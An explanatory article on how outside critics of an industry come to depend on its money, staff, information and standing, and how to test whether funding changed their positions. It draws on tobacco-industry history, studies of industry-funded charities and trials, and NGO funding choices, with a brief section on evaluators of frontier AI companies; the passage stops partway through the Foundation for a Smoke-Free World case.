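# How outside critics of an industry stay independent of its money and influence

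## Outside critics and the ways they come to depend on an industry

An outside critic is a body that publicly judges an industry's conduct and is not part of a company or trade association. Examples include churches, professional bodies, academic ethicists, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and the bodies that write technical standards. Few can fine a company or close it down, so they rely on the public's trust in their judgement. That trust suffers when a critic gets its income, staff or facts from the companies it judges. Most critics still depend on an industry for something, because industries hold much of the money and nearly all of the inside knowledge. Anyone setting up such a body, or deciding whether to trust one, needs to know how this dependence arises and how it affects people's judgement.

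### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

By late 1953 researchers had published at least five epidemiological studies on smoking and lung cancer, and newspapers and magazines had reported them. The medical historian Allan Brandt described the cigarette makers' response in written testimony for the US government's case against them. On 14 December the heads of all the major companies except Liggett met John Hill of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The executives had in mind a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information". Hill doubted this would work, because a campaign that merely called the harms unproven might look self-interested. He advised them to sponsor research, and they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee instead.

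The companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers. In the text, which *TIRC Announced* reproduces, they promised that a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run the research, with advice from a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". Fourteen companies and trade associations signed the advertisement, so the source of the money was public.

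What readers could not see was who would make the choices. According to Brandt, a group of Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists picked the scientific director. The executive director had no scientific background and had come from Hill and Knowlton. The first chairman had just retired as head of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and a committee of industry lawyers watched over the whole operation. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a reference page on the body's history, gives the research areas that the scientific director listed in 1959: heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Smoking is missing. (Liggett noticed. In a private document of 1958 it complained that nearly all the projects had no direct bearing on smoking and lung cancer.)

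The body became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and lasted until 1998, when a settlement between the companies and US states required its dissolution. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, and she forbade them to recreate the council in form or function. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld most of her ruling and noted that the manufacturers had created the council, chosen its members and staffed its board with their own executives.

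Before the Plaza meeting, many researchers urged the companies to give the money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that the public would believe only an independent assessment. The industry would have paid either way, but by setting up its own body it kept control of the research questions.

The case is extreme, since a court found fraud and most ties between critics and companies don't involve any. It is useful because the documents became public and it involves several kinds of influence at once.

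### The critics and what they can do to a company

Churches often own shares through pension funds and endowments. They can vote those shares or sell them, and explain why to a large congregation. Universities can also use their shares this way, and in the apartheid years campaigners pressed them to sell their holdings in companies that did business in South Africa. When an institution sells, another investor buys the shares, so the company may lose little money, but the public criticism can still hurt it.

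A professional body, such as a medical association, can withhold approval from a company. Society lets professions set their own educational and ethical standards and expects competence and trustworthiness in return. A profession's refusal to be associated with a company therefore carries weight. Scientific societies can do much the same. Hedley (2004), in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, set out the position of an international society for the prevention of tobacco-induced disease after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged money from a Philip Morris research programme. A company that funds research partly to look like a normal member of the scientific community loses some of that appearance when a scientific society declines to treat it as one.

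Academic ethicists usually work as individuals. They write, testify and sit on advisory boards, and they can offer a company their arguments and reputation or withhold them. When a respected philosopher calls a company's practice defensible, the company gains support that its own press office could not provide.

NGOs shame companies, and some also test products and go to court. Consumer Reports (1955) published its own laboratory measurements of nicotine and tar in cigarettes a year after the tobacco industry's Frank Statement, and in 1958 the American Cancer Society accused the industry's research committee of misleading the public. Half a century later, the Society and five other groups joined the government's case against the tobacco companies to argue for tougher remedies.

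Standards bodies write the technical specifications that buyers, insurers and regulators adopt. A standard can therefore keep a product out of a market without anyone denouncing its maker, or allow a bad product to be certified and sold.

### What critics need

An industry can supply four things that a critic needs: money, people, access to information, and standing. Each can bias judgement in three ways. Companies select the critics they find friendly, critics avoid whatever might lose them support, and people who receive a favour want to return it.

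Funding is the clearest example of selection. Suppose a hundred competent scientists study a disease. Ninety think a certain product is the main cause, and ten honestly suspect heredity. If each publishes one paper a year, 10% of the papers support heredity. If the product's maker then gives the ten grants that let them publish five papers each a year, the share rises to 50 papers out of 140, or about 36%. Nobody has changed their mind or altered a result, yet a reader who counts papers will think the question is far more open than the scientists do.

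The cigarette companies did roughly this. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) describes their effort to amplify scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research. The companies also went well beyond it. Kessler wrote, in a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, that industry lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". According to the D.C. Circuit, the council itself paid for "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for litigation.

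Some of the scientists who took part saw no problem. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, an article from the apartheid years, presents the view of a researcher named Sato, who sat on the council's scientific advisory board. Sato held that the use of research money matters and its source does not. He told a joke about a scientist with a machine in his basement that takes in dirty money at the top and lets it out clean at the bottom. He was right that a well-run experiment on hormones gives the same answer whoever pays for it, but the funder can still influence the choice to study hormones. A board of entirely honest scientists, each doing good work on the grants in front of them, could therefore still help to keep attention off cigarettes.

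Anticipation is harder to catch. Imagine a small NGO that gets a third of its budget from one company, and whose director must choose between two equally good projects, one of which would embarrass that company. She picks the other. The company never asked her to, and may never learn that it had anything to fear. Because there is no threat and no message, an investigator who reads all the correspondence will find nothing. (Researchers have measured the effects of funding by other means, such as comparing the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored work.)

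Critics and industries influence each other through the people they hire. A critic needs staff who understand the product, and they are easiest to find in the industry. The industry can hire the critic's best analyst at twice the salary. An analyst who hopes for that offer has an incentive to seem reasonable to the industry, and one who came from the industry may share its assumptions without noticing. People who move between industries also bring their experience of dealing with critics. Robert Hockett, the tobacco committee's associate scientific director, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes him as well placed to pass on what he had learned there. Companies can also build up their own supply of outside experts. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* recounts Philip Morris's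 plan for regional teams of "independent" experts on secondhand smoke, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

Even a rich and well-staffed critic still needs information. Anyone can collect some facts, as when a consumer group buys cigarettes and measures the tar, but others are in company files. In 1959 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, wrote an internal summary of some thirty hydrocarbons that the company's laboratory had found in cigarette smoke, eight of which caused cancer on the skin of mice. No outside scientist had yet reported three of the listed hydrocarbons, including one potent carcinogen. A critic who wants to see such a file has to ask the company, which can choose to share it only with critics who are polite.

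Public agencies can also come to depend on an industry. When the US National Cancer Institute planned its work on a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco companies onto the planning group. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that the agency did so because it thought the companies wanted safer cigarettes and knew things about the product that it did not, and because they would have to carry out whatever the group decided. These reasons were reasonable, but a committee that needs certain members to do its work will be slow to propose anything that might make them leave.

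Standing is the hardest of the four to pin down. A critic needs people to listen, and a company can help by inviting it to meetings, quoting its reports or adopting its code of conduct. A critic that companies treat as sensible gets a hearing that its rivals don't, but risks losing it with every harsh report. Companies also want standing, and critics can give it to them. When an Institute of Medicine committee was preparing a report on tobacco products for the US Food and Drug Administration, Philip Morris made the first contact. It pointed to Canadian expert committees that included industry scientists and stressed the value of involving all stakeholders. The committee wanted to hear from everyone, so it invited the companies in. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* argues that this made the health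 establishment and the tobacco industry look like two legitimate sides in need of a mediator. Even if the committee was right to listen, the companies benefited from being included. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* similarly places the companies' interest in scientific conferences in the context of a decades-long effort to look scientifically credible.

Critics can come to depend on an industry without anyone taking a bribe or lying. A funder may prefer researchers whose ideas it likes, an employee may want a better job, and most people feel some warmth towards those who have been generous to them. So even when a critic says truthfully that nobody has ever told it what to say, this is only weak evidence that it is independent.

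### Conflict of interest, capture and independence

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgement. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 definition, which Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* quotes, is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The secondary interest can be money, but the Institute also counted the wish for advancement and recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of Interest* entry adds ideological interests, and states that a conflict exists even when it has influenced nobody. Someone who points out a conflict is therefore not accusing anyone of bias, although the people concerned often hear it that way.

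A body meant to check an industry is captured when it regularly serves that industry's interests. One grant or one bad decision is not enough. The tobacco committee is an unusual example because it served the companies from its first day, rather than being captured later.

Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a body has the standing to judge. A critic can lose it through incompetence as well as through ties to the industry. A captured body can keep its legitimacy for years, which makes such a body valuable to an industry.

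People often confuse two kinds of independence. A critic is independent in fact when the industry does not alter what the critic studies, finds or says. It is independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew all its ties to the industry would still trust its judgement. Suppose a company makes a pesticide, and four bodies report on whether the pesticide kills bees.

| | An outsider who knew the ties would trust the body | An outsider who knew the ties would not |
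|---|---|---|
| **The maker does not alter the work** | A consumer association lives on subscriptions, buys the pesticide in a shop and publishes what it finds. | A university laboratory runs its study on the maker's grant. The maker never interferes, and the laboratory would have reported the same without the grant. |
| **The maker alters the work** | An institute takes no industry money and uses field data that the maker gives to any researcher who asks. The maker's staff have quietly removed the worst trials. | A research council founded by the maker studies only the questions that the maker's appointees choose. |

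The laboratory and the institute need different remedies. Disclosure rules would reveal the laboratory's tie to its funder, and finding another funder would remove its critics' objection. Those rules wouldn't help with the institute, which has no suspicious tie to disclose or cut and whose staff have done nothing wrong. Its problem can be discovered only by checking the data against another source.

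The tobacco committee did not have independence in appearance in 1954, even though many readers presumably believed the advertisement. The test is what an outsider who knew all the ties would think, and those readers did not know who had planned the committee or who would choose its director.

The appearance of bias can do harm even when the work is sound. In its 2009 report, the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, warned about guidelines for doctors that "are biased or may be viewed as biased" towards a sponsor's products. Doctors may ignore a guideline they distrust, which leaves their patients worse off if the guideline was right. But a body that attends only to appearances can end up like the institute with the doctored data.

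### Frontier AI companies and their evaluators

The same vocabulary applies to the newer industry of frontier AI. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests these models or reviews a developer's safety practices. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Evaluators may need all four of the things an industry can supply, but their most pressing need is information. The consumer group that tested cigarettes in 1955 could buy them in a shop, but an evaluator generally needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or the records of its training.

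## How to check whether money has changed what a critic says

A critic's own assurances are weak evidence of independence, so an outsider has to compare what the critic says with who pays it. The outsider needs to list the critic's ties to the industry, compare its statements with those of critics that have no ties, and check whether they changed after the money arrived. The outsider also has to distinguish influence, where the money changed the critic's work, from selection, where the company funded a critic that already agreed with it. A critic selected this way may still be independent, even if it owes its larger audience to the company.

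### Listing the ties

A useful list of a critic's funding gives the payer, date, amount and purpose of each payment, its share of the critic's income, and any industry people on the critic's board. Critics' own statements are a poor source for this information. In *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020) pooled four studies of patient groups, the charities that represent people with a disease. Of the 642 groups that took money from drug or device makers, only 27% disclosed it on their websites. The four studies appeared between 2008 and 2012, so practice may have improved. Disclosure to US government agencies varied widely. At one agency's meetings, 20 of 22 funded speakers declared their funding, while none of nine funded groups did so in written comments to another agency. Fabbri and colleagues attribute this to the agencies'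 different disclosure requirements.

*Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes patient groups' ties to industry as widespread and often under-reported. It also reports that most groups do not depend on industry money, although a few rely on it heavily. A list of a critic's funders therefore needs amounts as well as names.

Payers' records are often better than recipients'. In the United States, a company's charitable foundation must list every grant above $5,000 on a public tax form. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used these forms in *Hall of Mirrors* to study charities that comment on federal regulations. The forms give no identifying number for the recipient, so the researchers had to match names, cities and states against a master list of charities. The researchers could not trace gifts made directly by a company or its executives. An outsider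 who finds no payments may therefore have missed money given another way.

### Comparing funded critics with unfunded ones

Once the ties are known, the simplest test is to compare the conclusions of critics who have them with those of critics who don't. It works best when both groups judge the same evidence. Review articles on passive smoking came close to this, since their authors could all read the same research. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

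*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item in the BMJ, reported that reviewers with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. The figure is a ratio of odds, though most readers would wrongly take it to mean 88 times as often. The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 for reviewers with ties and 10 to 65 for those without, a ratio of about 94, which falls to 88 after adjustment for article quality and some other features. In percentages, the gap is 94% against 13%, or about sevenfold, which is still enormous. The item also reported that three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so a reader who relied on the authors' own statements would have missed much of the pattern.

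Researchers have made the same comparison many times for clinical trials. Trials suit it because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most reports declare their funding, and trials within one field are often alike enough to pool. The largest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies.

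Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to draw a useful conclusion.

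They also looked for an explanation in the studies' methods and did not find one. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But these checks miss a good deal. The University of Sydney (2017), where one of the review's authors worked, listed other points at which a sponsor can shift a result, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions. A company could run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival's. An outsider who checks only whether a critic worked carefully will miss this kind of influence.

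Selection could explain part of the gap in results. Companies presumably fund trials of products they have reason to think will work, and such trials would come out well whoever paid. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Selection explains this less well, because a promising drug should improve the results and the conclusions together.

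An outsider can also compare degrees of dependence on industry money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment, so the gap can't be attributed to funding alone.

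The evidence on critics is much thinner than the evidence on trials. Fabbri and colleagues found only four studies that related patient groups' funding to their positions or to the information they gave, and rated this evidence very low in quality. In the best known of these studies, Lin and colleagues (2017) examined responses to a draft guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that discouraged doctors from prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Of the 17 patient groups without industry funding, 15 supported the guideline, compared with four of the nine that had money from opioid makers.

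If funding had nothing to do with position, a gap at least that large in that direction would appear by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the five funded opponents had supported the guideline instead, that probability would be about 8%. Anyone comparing a couple of dozen critics should do this calculation before announcing a result.

Two of the other studies show how such comparisons go wrong. One covered 147 patient groups that opposed a US plan to cut spending on expensive drugs, and found that 110 of them, or 75%, had industry funding. That share is within the range of 43% to 83% found in the broad samples of patient groups that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed. Without the funding rate among groups that supported the plan or took no side, the 75% is little evidence that industry money affected the groups' positions.

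In the other study, researchers asked European patient and consumer groups about a proposal on how drug companies may inform patients. All six funded groups wanted a larger role for industry, and none of the five unfunded groups did. On broadcast advertising, however, funded and unfunded groups hardly differed. An outsider who picks the question after seeing the answers can usually find one that makes the funded groups look bad, so the outsider should choose it beforehand.

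### Looking at what changed after the money arrived

Funded and unfunded critics differ in many ways besides their funding. Comparing a critic with its own past avoids most of these differences, and *Hall of Mirrors* does this on a very large scale.

When a US federal agency plans a new rule, it publishes a draft, usually accepts comments for 30 to 60 days, and then issues the final rule with a discussion of the comments. Both companies and charities comment. Bertrand and colleagues collected 981,232 comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016 and linked them to grants from large companies' foundations. They then paired every company with every charity in each year, which gave more than 122 million combinations, and recorded whether both had commented on the same rule that year. Both had done so in 0.175% of the combinations.

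The researchers then measured how much more often it happened when the company had given the charity a grant in the same year or the year before. The answer depends heavily on what they hold constant.

| What Bertrand and colleagues compared | Extra chance that both comment on the same rule, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All pairs, allowing only for the year | 1.167 |
| All pairs, allowing also for how active each company and each charity generally is | 0.727 |
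| The same pair, in years with and without a recent grant | 0.133 |
| The same pair, allowing also for how active each side was in that particular year | 0.080 |

The first row mixes influence with shared interests. A drug company and the health charities it gives to would both comment on health rules even if no money changed hands. The third row controls for whatever stays constant about a pair, which removes nearly nine tenths of the link. The remaining 0.133 is the paper's headline result. It is 76% of 0.175, so a recent grant goes with a 76% rise in the chance of commenting on the donor's rule. Under the strictest comparison, the rise is 46%.

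The absolute increase is small, about 13 extra cases in every 10,000 pairings. But most pairings are far-fetched, and a large company has many grantees. For about a tenth of the average company's comments, a charity it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

To see whether the charities also said similar things, Bertrand and colleagues converted each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, giving more weight to words that few other comments used. They treated two comments as more similar when the proportions in their lists were closer. After a recent grant from a company, a charity's comment was closer to the company's than usual for that pair, by about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the similarity scores vary). The shift is small and statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers accept.

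Two comments can use similar words to express opposite opinions, so the researchers also compared how negative each comment was. Grants did not go systematically to charities that were at odds with the donor, and the tone of a charity's comment did not move measurably closer to the company's after a grant. The evidence that charities speak up more often after a grant is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change what they say.

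Agencies seem to notice when a company's recent grantee comments on the same rule as the company. In those cases, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters were also more than twice as likely to mention the company. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. In a blog post also titled *Hall of Mirrors*, Fisman, one of the researchers, goes further and describes the regulations themselves as closer to the company's comments. But the researchers measured only the discussion that accompanies each rule. An agency may discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it, so the result is better evidence that the agency considered the argument than that it accepted it.

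### Ruling out prior agreement

Comparing the same funder and critic over time accounts for lasting interests they share, but not for interests that arise suddenly. For example, a bank might notice that a housing charity already dislikes an agency's proposed rule on home loans, and give the charity a grant so that it can afford to write a long comment. The grant would come just before the comment, but it would not have changed the charity's opinion.

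Bertrand and colleagues tried to narrow this gap in two ways. First, they found that grants made in the year after a comment had no link with commenting in their strictest comparison. If a company and a charity had merely grown closer over several years, those later grants should have predicted comments too. Second, they compared comments to the same agency by the same kinds of company and charity. The texts were still slightly more alike after a grant, though again the result was significant only at the 10% level. They concede that a company might still time its gifts to coincide with sudden agreement.

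Even this benign version misleads the agency. An official who hears the same view from a bank and a housing charity gives it more weight, not knowing that the bank paid for the charity's comment and that nobody paid for comments on the other side.

Drug companies do choose which patient groups to fund, at least by disease. Gentilini and Parvanova (2023), in *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK*, matched the payments that 74 drug companies made to 341 patient groups in 2020 with the companies' products. About 90% of the money went to groups whose diseases the companies had drugs for, either on sale or in development. Whether companies also choose groups by opinion is harder to tell, because a group's opinions before its first grant may not be on record. An outsider who wants to know whether money changed a critic's views or went to a critic who already held them should start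 by looking for the critic's oldest statements on the subject.

Only an experiment removes selection altogether, because chance decides who can give. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which a participant chose between two producers' products on behalf of a third person, who bore the consequences. One producer, picked at random, could first give the participant a small gift. The participant earned nothing extra by favouring either producer, and the gift carried no information about the products. Participants still favoured the giver at the third person's expense, although they understood why they had received the gift. When the producer could have given a gift but chose not to, participants favoured the other producer.

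Neither prior agreement nor hope of a further payment can explain this result, so gifts can evidently sway a judgement through a sense of obligation alone. But the experiment involved small sums and single decisions by individuals. A charity may resist better than a student in a laboratory because it has a board, members and a reputation to lose, or it may do worse because it has salaries to pay.

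### Judging a single critic

These studies all report averages, which are a poor guide to any one organisation. In *Hall of Mirrors*, in years when a charity had a recent grant from a company, the two commented on the same rule in about 1.3% of cases. Comparing the same pairs in years with and without a recent grant attributes 0.13 percentage points of this to the grant. By this rough calculation, perhaps one in ten of the shared comments that followed a grant would not have happened without it. The true share may be higher, because a charity that gets a grant every year has no unfunded years to compare with. Even so, it would usually be wrong to say that a grant caused a particular shared comment.

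The same caution applies to the opioid letters. Lin and colleagues' full sample had 158 organisations, including doctors' associations. Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors’ Groups Blocked Opioid Reform* reported that organisations funded by opioid makers were more likely to oppose the guideline than those with no health-industry money. But *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study*, a hostile article by Anson on a news site for pain patients, reports that 38% of the funded organisations opposed it, so most did not. Anson also accused the study's two main authors of having their own conflict of interest.

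A funded critic may also be right. O'Reilly reported in *How the CDC's opioid prescribing guidance went astray* that three of the guideline's authors later wrote that others had misapplied it in ways that could harm patients, for example by cutting doses abruptly. They did not withdraw their advice. Still, an official who had dismissed every funded opponent might have missed some useful warnings.

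*Hall of Mirrors* describes how Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works for access to housing and credit in minority communities. The next year, both the bank and the institute argued against strict conditions in a proposed mortgage rule. According to a statement in Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, the institute sees such similarity as a sign that banks have taken its advice, and it denies that funding has ever influenced its advocacy. The statistics can't settle whether the money influenced the institute, because similarity between two texts doesn't show who persuaded whom.

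The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the conference filed comments backing the company's position on energy efficiency, using wording copied from the company's lobbying materials. Its director later said that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities. The copied text and the director's admission show that the money influenced the conference's position, which the grant alone would not prove.

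Strong evidence that a company wrote a supposedly independent document often arrives late. In the 1980s the International Advertising Association published two reports which concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used company documents and court testimony to show that the cigarette maker had written them. By then, more than twenty years later, opponents of advertising restrictions had long since used the reports in legislative hearings. Sometimes the evidence is easier to find. Analysts examined the computer files of written testimony in favour of a bailout for an Ohio utility and found that a lobbyist for the company had created all of them.

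### Silence

A critic that takes money may also stop talking about a subject. Comparing its statements won't reveal this, because there is no new statement to compare. The charity Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several US states and cities. It received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. This timing is consistent with payment for silence, but charities abandon campaigns for many reasons, and the dates alone don't show why this one ended.

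Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in *Hall of Mirrors*, the working paper that preceded the 2021 article, tested indirectly whether companies pay charities to stay silent. They reasoned that a company would have most cause to silence charities that regularly comment to a particular agency, since those are the ones likely to speak. If paying for silence were common, a donor's grant should increase comments less among these regular commenters than among other charities, or even reduce them. Instead, grants were associated with the largest increases among the regular commenters. The researchers concluded that paying for silence was probably less common than paying for comments, but they did not rule it out.

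The test can miss a company's influence in two ways. It measures only the net effect, so if a company encourages ten friendly experts and silences two hostile ones, the test will show only the encouragement. It also relies on comparing charities the company has funded with those it has not, so it can't distinguish a charity that never criticises the company because it hopes for a grant some day from one that has no criticism to make.

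A charity can reasonably fear losing grants if it criticises a donor. After the St Louis branch of the NAACP criticised coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, Peabody Coal, a frequent donor, stopped its grants. When the branch president asked why, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends." Other charities that hear such a story may keep quiet without receiving any money, and they won't appear in any list of payments.

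Omissions are easier to measure when there is an agreed list of what a critic should cover. One study in Fabbri and colleagues' review checked the websites of 16 advocacy groups for 17 facts about the possible harms of breast cancer screening, such as false alarms and the treatment of tumours that would never have caused trouble. Groups without industry funding mentioned ten on average, while funded groups mentioned fewer than four. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance, since a gap this large would arise about one time in ten if funding made no difference. But the method works for any critic whose subject has a known list of problems.

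Most critics have no list of the topics they could be expected to cover, so an outsider has to build one from what similar organisations publish. If five groups that follow an industry have all written about the same accident and a sixth has not, it is fair to ask the sixth why, though the reason may be a lack of staff. An outsider can also ask the critic which projects it considered and dropped, when and why, and compare those dates with the dates of its grants and grant applications. The critic can answer only if it has kept a record of these decisions from the start.

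## Choosing where an NGO's money comes from

An NGO can risk annoying a funder if it can survive without that funder's money. Before accepting money, a founder should therefore find out who could withdraw it and how quickly, and what else the NGO would give up by taking it. Some funding takes a lot of staff time to raise, and accepting money from certain sources drives away people whose trust the NGO needs.

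| Source | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | What it costs in reach or expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small donors and dues | Thousands of people, each for a small sum | Over months, faster after a scandal | Recruiting is expensive and favours causes that stir people |
| Sales to the public | Buyers | Over months, as subscriptions lapse | The NGO must cover what sells, and people who don't pay may not see the findings |
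| Philanthropy | A foundation's board or one rich person | Usually when a grant of a few years ends | Staff write proposals and adapt to the donor's interests |
| Company gifts | The company | At once, or at its next budget | Members and other critics may turn away, though the company may share know-how |
| Pooled voluntary industry money | The companies, singly or together | Often within a year | Much the same distrust, with less contact with any one company |
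| Levy | Ministers and the legislature, or the agency that awards the grants | Slowly for the levy, at the end of a term for a grant | Public grants bring paperwork and seldom pay for campaigning |
| Matched public and industry money | Either payer | At the next budget or the end of an agreement | The NGO works on subjects that both payers accept |

Members' dues best protect an NGO against pressure from any one payer, because losing a single member hardly matters. But members can leave in large numbers if they dislike what they hear, so an NGO may hesitate to tell them that a technology they hate is fairly safe. Philanthropy makes it easier to work on dull subjects, but foundations lose interest, and some hold fortunes made in the industry the NGO criticises, as happens with AI.

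### Concentration and reserves

Suppose an NGO raises and spends $10 million a year. In one version, a single donor gives $4 million and twelve others give $500,000 each. In the other, twenty donors give $500,000 each. Economists measure the concentration of a market by adding up the squares of the companies' shares, and the same sum works for donors:

- One donor at 40% and twelve at 5%: 0.40² + 12 × 0.05² = 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19
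- Twenty donors at 5%: 20 × 0.05² = 0.05

An NGO with a single donor would score 1. Dividing 1 by an NGO's score gives the number of donors, all giving equal amounts, that would produce the same concentration. That number is 20 for the second NGO and about 5 for the first, although the first has thirteen donors.

The sum is valid only if donors decide separately. If eight of the twenty donors are companies in one industry and would all leave after the same harsh report, they count as one donor with a 40% share, and the score rises to 0.19. A founder should therefore add together the shares of donors who would react alike before squaring them.

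The size of the reserve depends on how long the NGO would need to replace a donor or cut its spending. If the largest donor leaves without notice and the NGO closes the gap at a steady rate over 18 months, it is short of half the lost income on average, so it needs a reserve of the donor's annual gift × 1.5 × ½. That is $3 million for the $4 million donor and $375,000 for a $500,000 donor. (Both figures double if the NGO makes no progress until the last day.) An NGO that saves $300,000 a year would need ten years to build the $3 million reserve and 15 months to build the $375,000 one.

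Only money that the NGO can spend as it likes counts towards this reserve. Donors often restrict a gift to one project, and the NGO can't use that gift to pay its other staff when another donor leaves.

Relying on one large donor reduces paperwork, since twenty donors may each require a proposal and an annual report. A founder may reasonably start with a single backer and add others later, provided the NGO's reserve grows in the meantime.

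### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit founded in 1936, gets most of its income from what its readers pay. It takes no advertising, and its staff buy the products they test in ordinary shops without telling the makers. A manufacturer therefore cannot respond to a bad rating by cancelling advertising or withholding free samples. Buying the products is expensive, especially for cars, but it prevents makers from sending specially prepared samples. The organisation also has a policy against companies using its ratings in their advertisements.

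Consumer Reports' independence is not quite complete, because it earns a commission when readers buy through some of the links on its website. This gives it a small interest in readers buying something, but hardly any in which brand they choose.

Few other critics could fund themselves this way. People will pay for advice on a washing machine they are about to buy, but they are much less likely to pay for a study of how the factory affects a river, or of equipment that only hospitals buy. Subscriptions also keep some findings from people who can't afford to subscribe, so a critic that wants to warn everybody needs another source of money for that work.

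### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy

The Beyond Coal campaign of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, has tried since 2002 to stop and close coal-fired power plants. Michael Brune, who became the Club's executive director in March 2010, writes in its *Clean Energy* that he learned the Club had received more than $26 million since 2007 from individuals or subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, a large natural gas company. *TIME* magazine, in a story excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, put the sum at over $25 million and reported that most of it came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon, for Beyond Coal. Gas competes with coal in power generation, so a gas company could gain from the campaign even if the Club never praised gas.

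The Club did favour gas. According to Brune, its board had concluded from the science of the time that gas might be a necessary step away from coal. He says the first gifts came in the same period, so the dates don't show whether the money followed the board's opinion or helped to form it.

Meanwhile some chapters were growing alarmed about fracking, in which drillers pump water and chemicals into rock to release gas. *Fracking* (2012), one Sierra Club chapter's account, describes how its representatives lobbied the national board. They found that most board members knew very little about fracking, and that the few who did thought "best practices" and "tough regulations" would deal with the problem. The representatives suspected that something was wrong. Money may have influenced the board, or the board may simply have made up its mind about coal and not wanted to reopen the question. Once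 the representatives learned about the gifts, they had good reason to doubt any innocent explanation.

In August 2010 the Sierra Club's board agreed to stop taking money from the gas industry and from all other fossil fuel companies and executives. By the Club's own account in *TIME*, it gave up another $30 million in promised gifts. It could do so because it had a large membership and other donors. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg's foundation pledged $50 million to the Club's Beyond Coal campaign. That replaced the gas money with money from a donor who did not sell fuel, but the campaign still relied heavily on one rich man.

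The Club did not tell the public about the gas money until February 2012, about 18 months after it stopped taking it. Days before *TIME* published the story, Corporate Crime Reporter, a hostile newsletter pursuing the same story, accused the Club of trying to mislead its members about the money. Brune was right to refuse the gifts, but the Club would have lost less trust if it had announced the decision in 2010.

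### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization official who had worked on the international tobacco control treaty, became its president. The foundation had its own board, and its rules were meant to keep the company out of its research. This was arm's-length funding, in which industry money passes through a separate body so that the payer can't control how it is used.

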